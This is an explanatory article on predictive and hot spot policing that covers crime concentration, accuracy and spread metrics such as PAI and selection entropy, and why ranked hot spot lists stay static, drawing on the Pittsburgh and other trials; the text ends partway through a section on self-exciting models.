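# Accuracy and equitable spread in predictive policing: why hot spot lists become static and how programmes balance the two aims

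## Hot spot policing and its two aims

Hot spot policing is the practice of sending extra police patrols to the few small places where a city records or expects the most crime. A hot spot may be a street corner, a block or one square of a map grid, and the extra patrol may be just one officer who parks there and walks around for 15 minutes. Place-based predictive policing does the same thing, but uses a statistical forecast instead of a count of past crimes. In both cases, the police department draws up a short list of places, often weekly, with two aims. The first is to cover as much of the coming crime as the available patrols can reach, and the second is to distribute those patrols equitably across the city. These aims conflict because the places with the most crime change slowly. An analyst who pursues only the first aim sends officers to nearly the same places every week, and other places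 with serious crime may stay off the list for years.

### How tightly crime clusters

Short lists make sense because of a regularity that the criminologist David Weisburd named the law of crime concentration in *The Law of Crime Concentration and the Criminology of Place* (2015). For a given measure of crime and a given small unit of geography, the share of units that accounts for a fixed proportion of crime, such as half, falls within a narrow range across cities. Weisburd's unit was the street segment, meaning both sides of a street between two intersections. Half of the recorded incidents fell on 4.2 per cent of segments in Sacramento and 6 per cent in Cincinnati, with Seattle, New York and Tel Aviv in between. In three small cities, the share was between 2.1 and 3.5 per cent. Weisburd used the eight cities for which he could get data, not a proper sample, so "law" overstates the evidence,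 but the range is still narrow for cities whose populations differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

The best-known case is Seattle, where Weisburd, Groff and Yang (2011), in *Understanding Developmental Crime Trajectories at Places*, matched 1.7 million crime reports from 1989 to 2004 to the city's 24,023 street segments. According to their 2012 book, half of each year's incidents occurred on between 4.7 and 6.1 per cent of segments, or roughly 1,100 to 1,500 (Weisburd's 2015 article gives 4.6 to 5.8 per cent). Over the same period, crime in the city as a whole fell by more than a fifth. One per cent of blocks, about 240, produced more than a fifth of all incidents, according to the National Institute of Justice's *In Brief* (2011), and some areas with a bad reputation had high crime on certain blocks and little or none on the others.

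*Measuring Marginal Crime Concentration* warns that an over-emphasis on place could crowd out other approaches, such as social services, if the evidence on concentration is misleading. That evidence can easily mislead for rare crimes, because a hundred shootings in a city of ten thousand blocks can occur on at most one per cent of the blocks, even if they are distributed at random. Chance alone does not explain the concentration in Seattle, however. The city had about 106,000 incidents a year, more than four per street segment, and a random distribution would put half of them on roughly a third of the segments, rather than the observed twentieth.

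Weisburd's law concerns only the proportion of streets where crime concentrates, so half of the crime could in principle occur on a different five per cent of streets each year. In Seattle, however, most blocks kept about the same level of crime for all sixteen years, while crime on some others rose or fell. A chronic hot spot is a place where crime stays high for years, and a temporary hot spot is one where crime rises above its own usual level for a short time.

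### The weekly routine

An analyst begins by dividing the map into equal squares, called grid cells. In Pittsburgh they measured 500 feet on a side, and the squares of PredPol, once the most widely used commercial forecasting program, were about as large. The analyst then estimates how many crimes of the chosen kinds each cell will have in the coming week, sorts the cells from highest to lowest, and takes them from the top until the available patrols run out. Officers get the list and visit the places on it. A week later the analyst adds the new crime reports and repeats the exercise. (Some of those reports exist only because officers were there to write them, which is how a feedback loop can start.)

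Patrol time is limited because officers make most hot spot visits between emergency calls. If a car crew has two free hours in a shift, as it might on a quiet day, it can make six fifteen-minute visits, allowing five minutes' drive for each. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reports many cases in which planned visits did not happen. During an experiment in Minneapolis, the extra patrol disappeared over the summer, when calls peaked and officers took their holidays. In Philadelphia, supervisors pulled officers out of the hot spots to deal with problems elsewhere. Protecting crews from redeployment helps. Police in Southend-on-Sea, England, did this, and the crews completed over 98 per cent of planned patrols on time, according to the Youth Endowment Fund's *Hot spots policing*.

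Lengthening the list does not solve the shortage, because each place then receives a smaller dose of patrol, measured in visits or minutes. Dose seems to matter. Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?*, found larger reductions in crime where police added more patrol. In a city like Seattle, more than a thousand street segments account for half the crime. Each car covers only a handful of places, so most of those segments get no extra visit in any given week.

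### Counting crimes, forecasting places, forecasting persons

Plain hot spot policing uses crime from the last year or month as its estimate for next week. The analyst counts incidents in each cell, or smooths the points into a heat map using kernel density estimation. Predictive policing replaces the count with a model. PredPol's designers borrowed theirs from the study of earthquake aftershocks. Another method, risk terrain modelling, uses features of the surroundings, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, so it can flag a place before anyone has reported a crime there.

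Predictive policing differs little from hot spot policing, and it is unclear what the model adds. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which used crime data from Baltimore, found PredPol more accurate than heat maps in most scenarios. But greater accuracy in a simulation does not necessarily mean less crime. *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, Jillian Snider's July 2026 survey of the field for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in which police using a forecasting model achieved no meaningful drop in property crime compared with similar areas without it. Snider also cites a 2024 review that screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met the strictest standard of evidence. She concludes that where such prediction works, it is hard to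 isolate what the algorithm adds beyond a well-drawn pin map. The evidence for the patrols themselves therefore comes mostly from hot spot policing without a predictive model.

Some programmes make forecasts about people instead of places. From 2012, Chicago's police gave residents a score from 0 to 500 for their predicted likelihood of shooting someone or being shot. Such programmes raise problems of due process and stigma that a list of street corners does not, and they are a separate subject.

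### Do the patrols reduce crime?

The first randomised trial of hot spot policing took place in Minneapolis, and its results came out in 1995. Researchers randomly assigned 110 clusters of high-crime addresses to doubled patrol or patrol as usual. Crime calls fell by 6 to 13 per cent at the places with doubled patrol, according to an earlier part of the same R Street Institute series. Observers spent 7,542 hours at the sites and saw about half as much disorder where patrol was doubled.

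Braga and colleagues pooled the trials that followed. They searched for studies up to February 2017 and found 65, containing 78 separate tests; 27 of the studies were randomised. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the 78 tests. The average effect, measured by Cohen's d, was 0.132. Cohen's d expresses the difference between treated and untreated places in standard deviations, and a value of 0.2 conventionally counts as small.

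That scale suits crime counts badly. It gives different results depending on whether one divides the counts by area, by time or by both, and the conversion behind it treats crime as a yes-or-no outcome. Braga and Weisburd (2020), in *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?*, therefore recalculated 60 of the tests with a ratio of rates. Suppose recorded crime falls from 100 to 80 in the treated places and from 100 to 95 in the comparison places. Without extra patrol, one would have expected 95 in the treated places too, and 80 is about 16 per cent below that. Braga and Weisburd also obtained an average reduction of 16 per cent, against 8.1 per cent by the older measure.

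The 16 per cent figure is the better headline number, but it is probably somewhat high. In the 2019 review, randomised trials gave a smaller effect (0.109) than other designs (0.171), and the gap was wider between journal articles (0.200) and unpublished reports, theses and working papers (0.060). Later summaries add less new evidence than their dates suggest. Turchan and Braga (2024), in *The effects of hot spots policing on violence*, found significant reductions in violence across 38 tests, but took those tests from the earlier review.

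An old objection to hot spot policing is that offenders simply move round the corner. Braga and colleagues checked this in 40 tests. In 29 of them, the results leaned towards less crime in the surrounding streets too, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Only one test, of foot patrols in Philadelphia, showed statistically significant displacement in their pooled analysis. In a large experiment in Bogotá, however, the evidence suggested that property crime rose nearby by more than it fell on the targeted streets. Nearly all of these tests looked only at the immediate surroundings, so they would have missed crime that moved across town.

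Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of extra patrol across whole beats, precincts or cities and found an average crime reduction of 6 or 9 per cent, depending on the method; only the higher figure was statistically significant. These figures are not directly comparable with the 16 per cent reduction in hot spots because they cover larger areas. A 16 per cent cut in places that hold a quarter of a city's crime reduces the city's total by only 4 per cent. In a Dallas experiment, crime fell by 21 per cent in the treated hot spots, but there was no significant difference across the beat. The case for concentrating patrols rather than spreading them therefore rests partly on the reasoning that an officer can deter only crimes that would otherwise have happened nearby, and on most streets in most weeks there are none. This reasoning is good, and Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues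 accept it, but they still suggest combining hot spot units with general patrols that know where crime clusters.

### Where the programmes stand in 2026

Large American police departments commonly use hot spot policing. According to federal figures cited by the R Street Institute, every US agency serving 250,000 people or more used data to find hot spots in 2020, though only 27 per cent of all agencies did. In England, Thames Valley Police have been testing a phone app that shows officers which hot spots to patrol and records how long they spend there.

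Predictive policing has largely declined as a separate product. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, California, where the company began, banned predictive policing the same year. SoundThinking later took over PredPol's clients and now sells forecasting as part of a larger package. The European Union's ban, in force since February 2025, covers systems that profile individuals. Pittsburgh, where researchers used separate lists for chronic and temporary hot spots during a year-long trial, has ended its programme.

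### Three cells and one patrol

The first aim is accuracy. Its standard measure is captured crime, the share of a city's later crime that falls inside the selected hot spots. This measures the accuracy of the forecast rather than the crime prevented. The second aim is equitable spread, which is how widely and evenly the selected hot spots are distributed across the city over time.

Suppose a town has three cells and one patrol slot a week. Every week, cell A has six crimes, cell B has five and cell C has one, which makes 144 crimes over twelve weeks.

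| Plan for twelve weeks | Weeks in A, B and C | Crimes in the selected cell | Captured crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the highest forecast | 12, 0, 0 | 72 | 50% |
| Alternate between A and B | 6, 6, 0 | 66 | 46% |
| Rotate through all three | 4, 4, 4 | 48 | 33% |

Under the first plan, B never gets the extra patrol, although it has five-sixths as much crime as A. Including B lowers the share of crime captured by four percentage points. Including C as well lowers it by another thirteen, and C then gets as many visits as A with a sixth of the crime. Few would call that equitable either, so the most even distribution is not necessarily the fairest.

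Residents of B may not all welcome the officers, because patrol exposes people to stops and suspicion as well as protecting them. In St. Louis County, Missouri, extra patrol lowered residents' trust in the police in the short term, although residents later became more willing to cooperate. Only seven of the 65 studies in the 2019 review examined community relations, so there is far less evidence on how residents view these patrols than on how the patrols affect crime.

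An even spread across places also differs from equality between groups of people. In the Baltimore simulation, basing the heat map on data from a longer period made it more accurate and treated neighbourhoods more evenly, but worsened the racial balance. Whether and how badly accuracy and fairness conflict depends on the kind of fairness measured and on where different groups live.

The forecasts in the example are already perfect, so better forecasting would not get cell B onto the hot spot list. B ranks below cell A every week because it has one fewer crime.

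## Scoring a list of hot spots for captured crime and for spread

A real list may name dozens of cells in each of 52 weeks, which is too many to compare by eye, so an analyst needs numbers to tell whether one list is better than another. An invented city slightly larger than the three-cell example can show how the usual scores work.

The city has 100 equal cells and, in the week after the forecast, 100 crimes, so every count is also a percentage. The analyst has numbered the cells by forecast crime, highest first. Cell 1 has 12 crimes, cell 2 has 10, cell 3 has 6, cell 4 has 8, cell 5 has 4 and cell 6 has 3. Cells 7 to 12 have two each. Cell 40, where the analyst expected little crime, has 9. The police can usually patrol three cells, and five at most.

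### The capture curve

To draw a capture curve, the analyst goes down the ranked list, adding up the crimes, and plots the running total against the share of the city's area selected. The top cell captures 12 per cent of the city's crime, the top two capture 22, the top three 28, the top four 36 and the top five 40. The curve climbs steeply and then flattens, because cells further down the list tend to have less crime. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020), the study of the Pittsburgh programme, uses such curves to compare forecasting models. A model whose curve is the highest everywhere is the most accurate however many cells the police can patrol.

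The curves often cross, and they can then be compared by a single number, the partial area under each curve. This is the area between the curve and the horizontal axis, up to the largest share of the city that the police could patrol. With straight lines between the points, the five strips under the invented city's curve measure 6, 17, 25, 32 and 38, which add up to 118. Dividing by the five percentage points of area shows that the ranking captures an average of 23.6 per cent of crime across all list sizes up to five cells. Random selection would average 2.5 per cent.

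The division is worth doing because raw partial areas depend on the units. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report partial areas for Pittsburgh of up to 1.31 after multiplying by 100, with the curve cut off at 1 per cent of the city. If both axes were in plain fractions, even a perfect forecast could score only 1.00, so the table must use some other scale. It can still be used to rank the models. But a police force that always has exactly three slots doesn't need the partial area, since it can use the captured crime at three cells, which is 28 per cent.

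Whichever measure the analyst uses, it must be calculated from crimes that happened after the forecast. Wheeler, a criminologist who blogs about crime analysis, selected the 1 per cent of cells in Raleigh, North Carolina, with the most thefts from vehicles between 2014 and 2019. Those cells had about 21 per cent of the thefts in that period, but only 17 per cent of the thefts in 2020 and early 2021. Presumably some of them made the list because their thefts were unusually high by chance.

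The test also has to run for many periods. Adepeju, Rosser and Cheng (2016), in *Novel evaluation metrics for sparse spatio-temporal point process hotspot predictions*, tested forecasts for the London borough of Camden on 100 consecutive days. Their most accurate method captured 60 per cent of violent crime on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points from day to day. With that much variation, comparing two averages alone could easily mislead, so they compared methods on the same days and used a statistical test of whether the daily differences consistently favoured one method.

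### The Predictive Accuracy Index

Captured crime rises with the area selected, and a list that names the whole city captures everything. Chainey, Tompson and Uhlig (2008), in *The Utility of Hotspot Mapping for Predicting Spatial Patterns of Crime*, introduced the Predictive Accuracy Index (PAI) to correct for this:

PAI = (n / N) ÷ (a / A)

Here n is the number of crimes in the selected cells, N is the number in the city, a is the selected area and A is the area of the city. A list that captures 80 per cent of crime in 40 per cent of the area has a PAI of 2, and one that captures 25 per cent of crime in half the area has a PAI of 0.5. In the invented city, the top three cells have a PAI of 28 ÷ 3, or 9.3, so crime is 9.3 times as dense there as in the whole city. Wheeler treats 10 as a rough benchmark because, under Weisburd's law, about 5 per cent of places account for half of crime.

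PAI tends to be higher for shorter lists. Cell 1 alone scores 12, the top three cells score 9.3 and the top five score 8, so the police would get their best score by patrolling only cell 1. *Considerations for developing predictive models of crime* (Joshi, D'Ath and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a model that finds only the worst hot spot scores 10 and one that finds the worst three scores 9. PAI is an average density, so even when the cells are ranked perfectly from most to least dense, each less dense cell added to the list lowers the score.

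The highest possible score also falls as the selected area grows, since no list can capture more than all the crime. The maximum is 100 for a list covering 1 per cent of the area and 5 for one covering 20 per cent. Adepeju and colleagues selected 20 per cent of Camden, and their best forecast for shoplifting scored 4.58, which is close to the maximum but less than half of Wheeler's benchmark.

A PAI of 1 is also easy to beat for crimes that can happen only in certain places. Adepeju and colleagues drew cells at random from those with at least one recorded shoplifting. This random list scored 4.08, while a heat map of the previous 60 days scored 3.72. Parks and railway land have no shops, so avoiding them accounts for most of the apparent skill. An analyst could likewise raise a city's PAI by extending the map to include a reservoir where no crime occurs.

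*A Spatio-Temporal Kernel Density Estimation Framework for Predictive Crime Hotspot Mapping* (2020) plots PAI over a wide range of list sizes instead of reporting it at one arbitrary size. Joshi and colleagues raise the area share in the denominator to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives captured crime and a power of 1 gives ordinary PAI, and the analyst can search for a power at which the score peaks at the area the police can patrol. This seems more elaborate than necessary. If the police can patrol 3 per cent of the city, the analyst can compare lists that cover 3 per cent. Captured crime, PAI and Joshi and colleagues' score all rank lists of the same area in the same order.

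The Prediction Efficiency Index (PEI) is more useful because it helps separate poor forecasting from dispersed crime. *Burglary in London* (2019) defines it as the crime captured divided by the most that any selection of equal area could have captured. In hindsight, the best three cells in the invented city were 1, 2 and 40, with 31 crimes. The list captured 28, so its PEI is 90 per cent. But if the nine crimes in cell 40 were a fluke, no forecaster could have predicted them. For rare crimes over short periods, the best selection in hindsight consists largely of flukes. White and Hunt (2022), in *Measuring How Relatively “Good” a Hot-spot Map Is*, add that the ideal cells may be too far apart to patrol conveniently. They found that PAI was still the dominant measure in practice, despite its known faults.

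### Selection entropy, footprint and persistence

All of these accuracy scores would stay the same if the police went back to cells 1, 2 and 3 every week for ten years and the crimes stayed where they were. To measure spread, Fitzpatrick and colleagues devised selection entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The analyst divides the number of times each cell appears on the list over the whole period by the total number of selections to get the cell's share, p. Cells that never appear add nothing to the sum. A list with three slots a week has twelve selections over four weeks. If the same three cells fill the slots every week, each has a share of 4/12, or one third. The base-2 logarithm of one third is −1.58, so each cell contributes 1/3 × 1.58 = 0.53, and the total is 1.58 bits. If all twelve selections go to different cells, each has a share of one twelfth and the total is 3.58 bits.

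Bits are hard to picture, so it helps to convert entropy to an effective number of cells, 2^H. This is the number of cells that would give the same entropy if the police selected each of them equally often. An entropy of 1.58 bits corresponds to 3 cells and 3.58 bits to 12, with each extra bit doubling the number.

Two more lists show how the measures differ. A drifting list contains cells 1, 2 and 3 for two weeks, then 1, 2 and 4, then 1, 5 and 6. An alternating list switches every week between cells 1 to 3 and cells 4 to 6. The table compares them with the static list and with an all-new list, which takes the next three cells in the ranking each week. The comparison assumes that the same crimes occur in the same cells every week.

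| List | Captured crime | Entropy (bits) | Effective cells | Footprint | Selections held by cells listed in over half the weeks | Average weekly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 28% | 1.58 | 3 | 3% | 100% | 0% |
| Drifting | 26% | 2.36 | 5.1 | 6% | 58% | 33% |
| Alternating | 22% | 2.58 | 6 | 6% | 0% | 100% |
| All-new | 14% | 3.58 | 12 | 12% | 0% | 100% |

The drifting list covers six cells, but its effective number of cells is 5.1 because cell 1 accounts for a third of the selections. Entropy also depends on the length of the list. A static list of 50 cells never changes, yet its entropy is 5.64 bits, far more than that of the all-new list in the table. Analysts should compare lists with the same number of slots over the same number of weeks. Otherwise, they can divide the effective number of cells by the number of slots, which gives 1 for any static list, 1.7 for the drifting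 list and 4 for the all-new one.

The footprint is the share of the city's area selected at least once, usually over a year, and is easier to explain to a city council. Over twelve months in Pittsburgh, the temporary hot spots had a footprint of 9.0 per cent and the chronic hot spots 1.8 per cent, with the same number of slots for each. But the footprint counts a cell selected once the same as a cell selected every week, so a few token visits to new places can enlarge it. It also tends to grow as the period gets longer.

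Persistence shows whether this has happened. Fitzpatrick and colleagues calculated the share of all selections that went to cells listed in more than 25, 50 or 75 per cent of weeks, or in every week. On the drifting list, cells 1, 2 and 3 each appear in more than a quarter of the weeks and together account for nine of the twelve selections, or 75 per cent. Cells 1 and 2 appear in more than half the weeks and account for 58 per cent. Only cell 1 meets the two highest thresholds, and it accounts for 33 per cent. Four weeks is too short for a real calculation, but over a year these shares show most plainly how static a list is.

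### Change from one list to the next

Entropy, footprint and persistence do not depend on the order of the selections. Adepeju and colleagues measured change directly with their dynamic variability index (DVI), which is the share of cells on the current list that were not on the previous one. If E cells are new and R cells repeat, DVI = E / (E + R). The drifting list's DVI is 0, 33 and 67 per cent for its three updates, an average of 33 per cent.

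A list can have a high DVI but little spread. The alternating list changes completely every week but uses only six cells. Pittsburgh's trial also alternated patrols, switching between two halves of each police zone so that no cell received them two weeks in a row. By this index, its patrol list changed by 100 per cent every week, even though the chronic hot spots kept returning to it.

A list can have a high DVI without following crime as it moves. For violent crime in Camden, the aftershock model behind PredPol captured 60 per cent of crimes and changed 4.5 per cent of its cells from one day to the next. A method that gives the most weight to recent crimes captured 52 per cent and changed 21 per cent. The random list captured 26 per cent and changed 71 per cent. It had the highest DVI for every crime type that Adepeju and colleagues tested, in Camden and on the South Side of Chicago. For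 vehicle theft in Chicago, the list that did not change at all in 100 days was the most accurate, by less than a percentage point. Joshi and colleagues therefore advise reading the index alongside accuracy. If crime does move, a good model should have a higher DVI than one that misses the movement.

Any figure for change also depends on the length of the period and the size of the cells. In *The Concentration-Dynamics Tradeoff in Crime Hot Spotting*, Mohler, Short and Brantingham (2017) measured how many robbery hot spots in Los Angeles persisted, defining hot spots as the busiest 200-metre-square cells that together accounted for a quarter of robberies. Only 2.9 per cent of these cells remained hot spots from week to week, compared with 47.2 per cent from year to year. For assault, the yearly overlap rose from 28.1 per cent with 200-metre cells to 63.3 per cent with 800-metre cells. These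 figures describe where crimes occurred rather than where a forecast would have sent officers, so a force can't use them to judge whether its own list is too static.

### Good scores for bad lists

A strict rotation through all 100 cells of the invented city would give the highest possible entropy, 6.64 bits, and a random list would come close over a long enough period. With three slots, either would capture about 3 per cent of crime. Entropy does not measure whether a cell needs a patrol, so it is useful only as a second score for lists that already capture a reasonable amount of crime.

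It also doesn't depend on where the cells lie, so twelve different cells in one neighbourhood have the same 3.58 bits as twelve across the city. Adepeju and colleagues measured how far the selected cells adjoin each other with a clumpiness index, which runs from −1 for a checkerboard to 1 for a single block. Wheeler tried making the Raleigh list more compact, which would make it easier to patrol. Raising the index from 0.08 to 0.17 reduced the PAI only from 17 to 16, but raising it to 0.64 reduced the PAI to 12.6. Clumpiness doesn't show which neighbourhoods the police leave out, so an analyst should also map the footprint. None of these scores shows who lives in the selected cells, so comparing racial groups requires census data and separate measures.

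Captured crime has a different weakness, in that it can fall when patrols succeed. Suppose officers in the invented city patrol cells 1, 2 and 3 and prevent a quarter of the 28 crimes there, with no effect elsewhere. Those cells now have 21 of the city's 93 recorded crimes, and captured crime drops from 28 to 23 per cent. If the patrols had prevented nothing, it would have stayed at 28 per cent. Officers who record extra offences while on patrol, by contrast, raise the score. Fitzpatrick and colleagues kept the programme's effects out of their models' scores by using three years of records from before it began.

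## Why ranking by predicted crime returns the same places

The ranking of a city's cells by predicted crime mostly stays the same from week to week, even though crime goes up and down. This is because the expected crime in a cell is the sum of two parts, and the part that changes quickly is usually much smaller than the other.

The larger part is the cell's base, the rate at which crimes happen there year after year because of the bars, shops and bus stops nearby. The other part is a short-lived rise, such as a run of assaults during a gang dispute or a burglar's return visits to a street that paid off. For cell i in week t,

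λᵢ(t) = μᵢ + rᵢ(t)

where λ is the expected number of crimes, μ is the base and r is the rise. PredPol's designers began from the same split. In their early model, as Johnson, McKenzie and Wong explain in *Predictive Policing*, a 2024 primer on the program's mathematics, a house's risk of burglary is a fixed value plus a changing value that jumps after each burglary and then decays.

An analyst with k patrol slots sorts the cells by λ and takes the top k. Cell j, which has the lower base, overtakes cell i only when

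rⱼ(t) − rᵢ(t) > μᵢ − μⱼ

j's extra rise has to be larger than the gap between the two bases. If the gaps are wide and the rises small, sorting by λ gives nearly the same order as sorting by μ, and μ takes years to change.

### How large a flare-up has to be

In the Pittsburgh trial, researchers selected chronic and temporary hot spots across the whole city every week but gave the police only half of them. The other half got policing as usual, including a few patrols that officers chose themselves. Fitzpatrick and colleagues counted 80 serious violent crimes (homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault) in 936 weeks of observation at untreated chronic cells, and 15 in the same number of weeks at untreated temporary ones. The whole city had 1,461 such crimes that year in roughly 7,200 cells.

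| Cells in Pittsburgh | Serious violent crimes per cell per week | Per cell per year | Weeks with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic hot spots, untreated | 0.085 | 4.4 | 92% |
| Temporary hot spots, untreated | 0.016 | 0.8 | 98% |
| Neighbours of hot spots, untreated | 0.014 | 0.7 | 99% |
| Average cell | 0.004 | 0.2 | 99.6% |

(The last column assumes that crimes in a cell occur independently of one another.)

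A temporary hot spot had 15 violent crimes, four times as many as the average cell but less than a fifth as many as a chronic hot spot, which had 80. Chance could easily have made the 15 a 10 or a 22, but neither would come close to 80. Violent crime in an average cell would have to rise more than twentyfold for the cell to compete for a place on a list ranked by volume.

These rates come from cells where a model forecast a flare-up, and some of those forecasts must have been false alarms. Suppose that only one in five of the temporary cells was flaring up and the rest were average. The real flare-ups would then have had about 0.064 crimes a week, not far below the rate in the chronic cells. But the analyst can't tell in advance which cells those are, so every temporary cell gets a forecast of 0.016. Flare-ups therefore rank below chronic hot spots partly because they are smaller and partly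 because they are harder to predict than chronic crime, which is nearly certain to continue.

### What a quiet week is worth

Even at Pittsburgh's chronic hot spots, 92 per cent of weeks pass without a serious violent crime, so a quiet week there is almost no evidence that the place has changed. Forecasters can use a standard statistical model, the gamma-Poisson, to calculate exactly how much to revise their estimate of the place's crime rate after such a week.

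The model assumes that each cell has its own steady rate and that crimes arrive at random around it. Across the city, the rates follow a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with most cells near zero and a long tail of busy ones. Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues, in *Reducing bias in estimates for the law of crime concentration*, use this model to measure how concentrated crime is. For a cell with n crimes in T weeks, the best estimate of its weekly rate is

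(a + n) / (b + T)

The constants *a* and *b* describe the city as a whole. They have the same effect as if the analyst had already watched each cell for *b* weeks and seen *a* crimes there. *Inferring hidden potentials in analytical regions* (2020) applies the same updating rule to map where crime suspects live in Medellín, with the expected number of suspects in place of *T*.

The illustrative values a = 0.1 and b = 25 give an average of 0.004 crimes a week. A cell with five violent crimes in the past 52 weeks has an estimated rate of 5.1 / 77, or 0.066. After one more week with no crime, its estimate falls to 5.1 / 78, or 0.065. A cell with no violent crimes in the same 52 weeks has an estimate of 0.0013, and a robbery there in the following week raises it to 1.1 / 78, or 0.014. The second cell's estimate is then eleven times what it was, but still less than a quarter of the first cell's.

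The formula pulls extreme rates towards the city's average, which is called shrinkage. Wheeler, in *sorting rates using empirical bayes* (2018), recommends it for ranking cities by police shootings, because small cities can have very high or very low rates by chance. On a grid, every cell has the same a, b and T, so shrinkage changes the estimates but not their order. The ranking depends only on n, so counting last year's crimes would produce the same list.

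An analyst who wants a list that changes more often might count only last week's crimes. Pittsburgh had about 28 serious violent crimes a week during the trial, so a one-week map would mark at most 28 of 7,200 cells, most of them with a single crime. Small counts make any rare crime look more concentrated than it is. Mohler, Brantingham and colleagues simulated a city where the busiest 5 per cent of cells truly accounted for about 22 per cent of crime. The usual calculation put that share near 100 per cent when there were few crimes, and was accurate only when there were several thousand. Much of the pattern on a short-window map is therefore due to chance and won't recur the next week.

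### The comparison of ten models in Pittsburgh

A more sophisticated model might find rises in crime that simple counting misses. Before their trial, Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested this on Pittsburgh records from June 2011 to June 2016, which contained 206,150 crime incidents and about a million 911 calls. They tuned ten forecasting models on the first two years. For each week of the next three years, they used each model to forecast serious violent crime one week ahead, based only on what the police would have known by then, and selected the top 1 per cent of cells. They retrained the models as they went, on the latest two years of data.

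The simplest model, a moving average, counted only each cell's own violent crimes over the past 12 months. The most elaborate were neural networks that could learn from past violence, lesser crimes such as vandalism, and 911 calls about gunshots or disturbances. In the table, accuracy is the partial area under the capture curve, in the researchers' units, and the last column gives selection entropy as an effective number of cells.

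| Model | Accuracy | Entropy (bits) | Effective cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month moving average | 1.31 | 6.38 | 83 |
| Neural network, each cell's own history | 1.23 | 8.42 | 343 |
| Neural network, with neighbouring cells | 1.23 | 8.21 | 296 |
| Convolutional neural network | 1.23 | 7.43 | 172 |
| Logistic regression on past counts | 1.14 | 7.06 | 133 |
| Self-exciting model with other crimes | 1.10 | 7.58 | 191 |
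| Kernel density estimation | 1.06 | 6.83 | 114 |
| Gaussian process regression | 1.05 | 6.30 | 79 |
| Logistic regression on crime clusters | 0.94 | 8.31 | 317 |
| Self-exciting model, violent crime only | 0.87 | 6.34 | 81 |

The moving average captured the most crime at every list size up to 3 per cent of the city, which is about as much as police can patrol. One per cent of the city is about 72 cells, and a list that names the same 72 cells every week has the lowest possible entropy, log₂ 72, or 6.2 bits. The moving average's entropy was barely higher at 6.38 bits, which gives an effective number of 83 cells for 72 slots. About 50 cells were on the list every week for three years, and they accounted for 69.6 per cent of its selections.

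The neural network that used each cell's own history did move around more. It had four times as many effective cells as the moving average, for a loss of only 6 per cent in accuracy. But 43.6 per cent of its selections still went to cells that it chose in more than three-quarters of the weeks. It had every opportunity to pick up short-term signals, with a year of weekly counts for each cell. Its designers trained it to forecast the number of crimes, though, and a model that does this well has to reproduce the bases, since they make up most of the number. More data and a cleverer model can sharpen the estimate of r, but they leave μ where it was. (The researchers later trained a version on deviations from each cell's own average, which removes the base from the target.)

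A list can be static without being accurate. The Gaussian process had even lower entropy than the moving average but was 20 per cent less accurate. One likely reason is that it smooths crime across neighbouring cells, as kernel density estimation does, while violent crime in Pittsburgh drops off sharply at the edge of a hot spot. In the trial, the neighbours of untreated hot spots had only about a quarter as much violent crime as the hot spots themselves, so a model that blurs the two can send patrols to the wrong cells.

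The ranking comes from one city and one group of rare crimes, and the models in the middle of the table are close enough that another three years of data might reorder them. The moving average's lead over the smoothing models looks more likely to hold.

### All or nothing at the cut-off

The worst cells in a city have far more crime than the rest, but the differences shrink further down the list, and patrols can cover only a limited number of cells. Suppose the last cell on the list has a rate of 0.060 crimes a week and the first cell below it has 0.058. Over a year, that is 3.1 crimes against 3.0, a difference of 3 per cent. At the Pittsburgh trial's average of 35.5 minutes of extra patrol a day, the first cell would get 216 hours in a year and the second would get none. Fitzpatrick and colleagues object to lists consisting only of chronic hot spots because many other places score nearly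 as high and receive little or no extra patrol.

If the two cells alternated on the list, it would capture about 0.05 fewer crimes a year, or one fewer every twenty years. Because this loss of accuracy is so small, Fitzpatrick and colleagues advise police to randomise patrols among chronic hot spots with similar predictions.

The difference between the two cells may be due to chance. A cell with a true rate of 0.060 averages about three crimes a year, but it could easily have two or five in any given year. Two equally dangerous cells can therefore fall on opposite sides of the cut-off by chance, and the chance difference stays in a 12-month average for up to 12 months. Exact ties are also common, because annual counts are small whole numbers. If the software breaks ties by cell number, as a simple sort may do, the same cell ranks higher every week even though its predicted rate is no higher.

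### What happens when the patrols work

Patrols reduce crime in the worst cells, but at most chronic hot spots the reduction is smaller than the gap between them and the cells that would replace them, so they stay on the list. In the Pittsburgh trial, chronic cells had 61 serious violent crimes in their treated weeks and 80 in the same number of untreated weeks, a reduction of 24 per cent. The rate in treated weeks was still 0.065 crimes a week, four times the rate at untreated temporary hot spots and sixteen times the city's average. Patrols would have to prevent about 80 per cent of the crime at a typical chronic cell to bring it down to the level of a temporary one.

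A cell near the cut-off, by contrast, could well drop off the list if continuous patrol lowered its crimes from 4.4 a year to 3.4. It would then lose its patrols because they had worked. Studies that Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite suggest that a patrol deters crime for only an hour or two after the officers leave, so crime would presumably go back to its old level and the cell return to the list some months later. A forecasting model could avoid this by taking past patrols into account, but the usual models treat the drop in crime as if the place itself had become safer.

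### Self-exciting models and the trials in Los Angeles and Kent

The main attempt to build short-term change into a crime forecast is the self-exciting model, the type of aftershock model behind PredPol. In such a model, each crime temporarily raises the risk of another one nearby. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (2015), write the rate of crime in a box as

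λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The sum covers all past crimes in the box, at times tᵢ. Each crime adds a boost that fades exponentially at rate ω. The number θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off. If θ is below 1, every chain of aftershocks eventually dies out.

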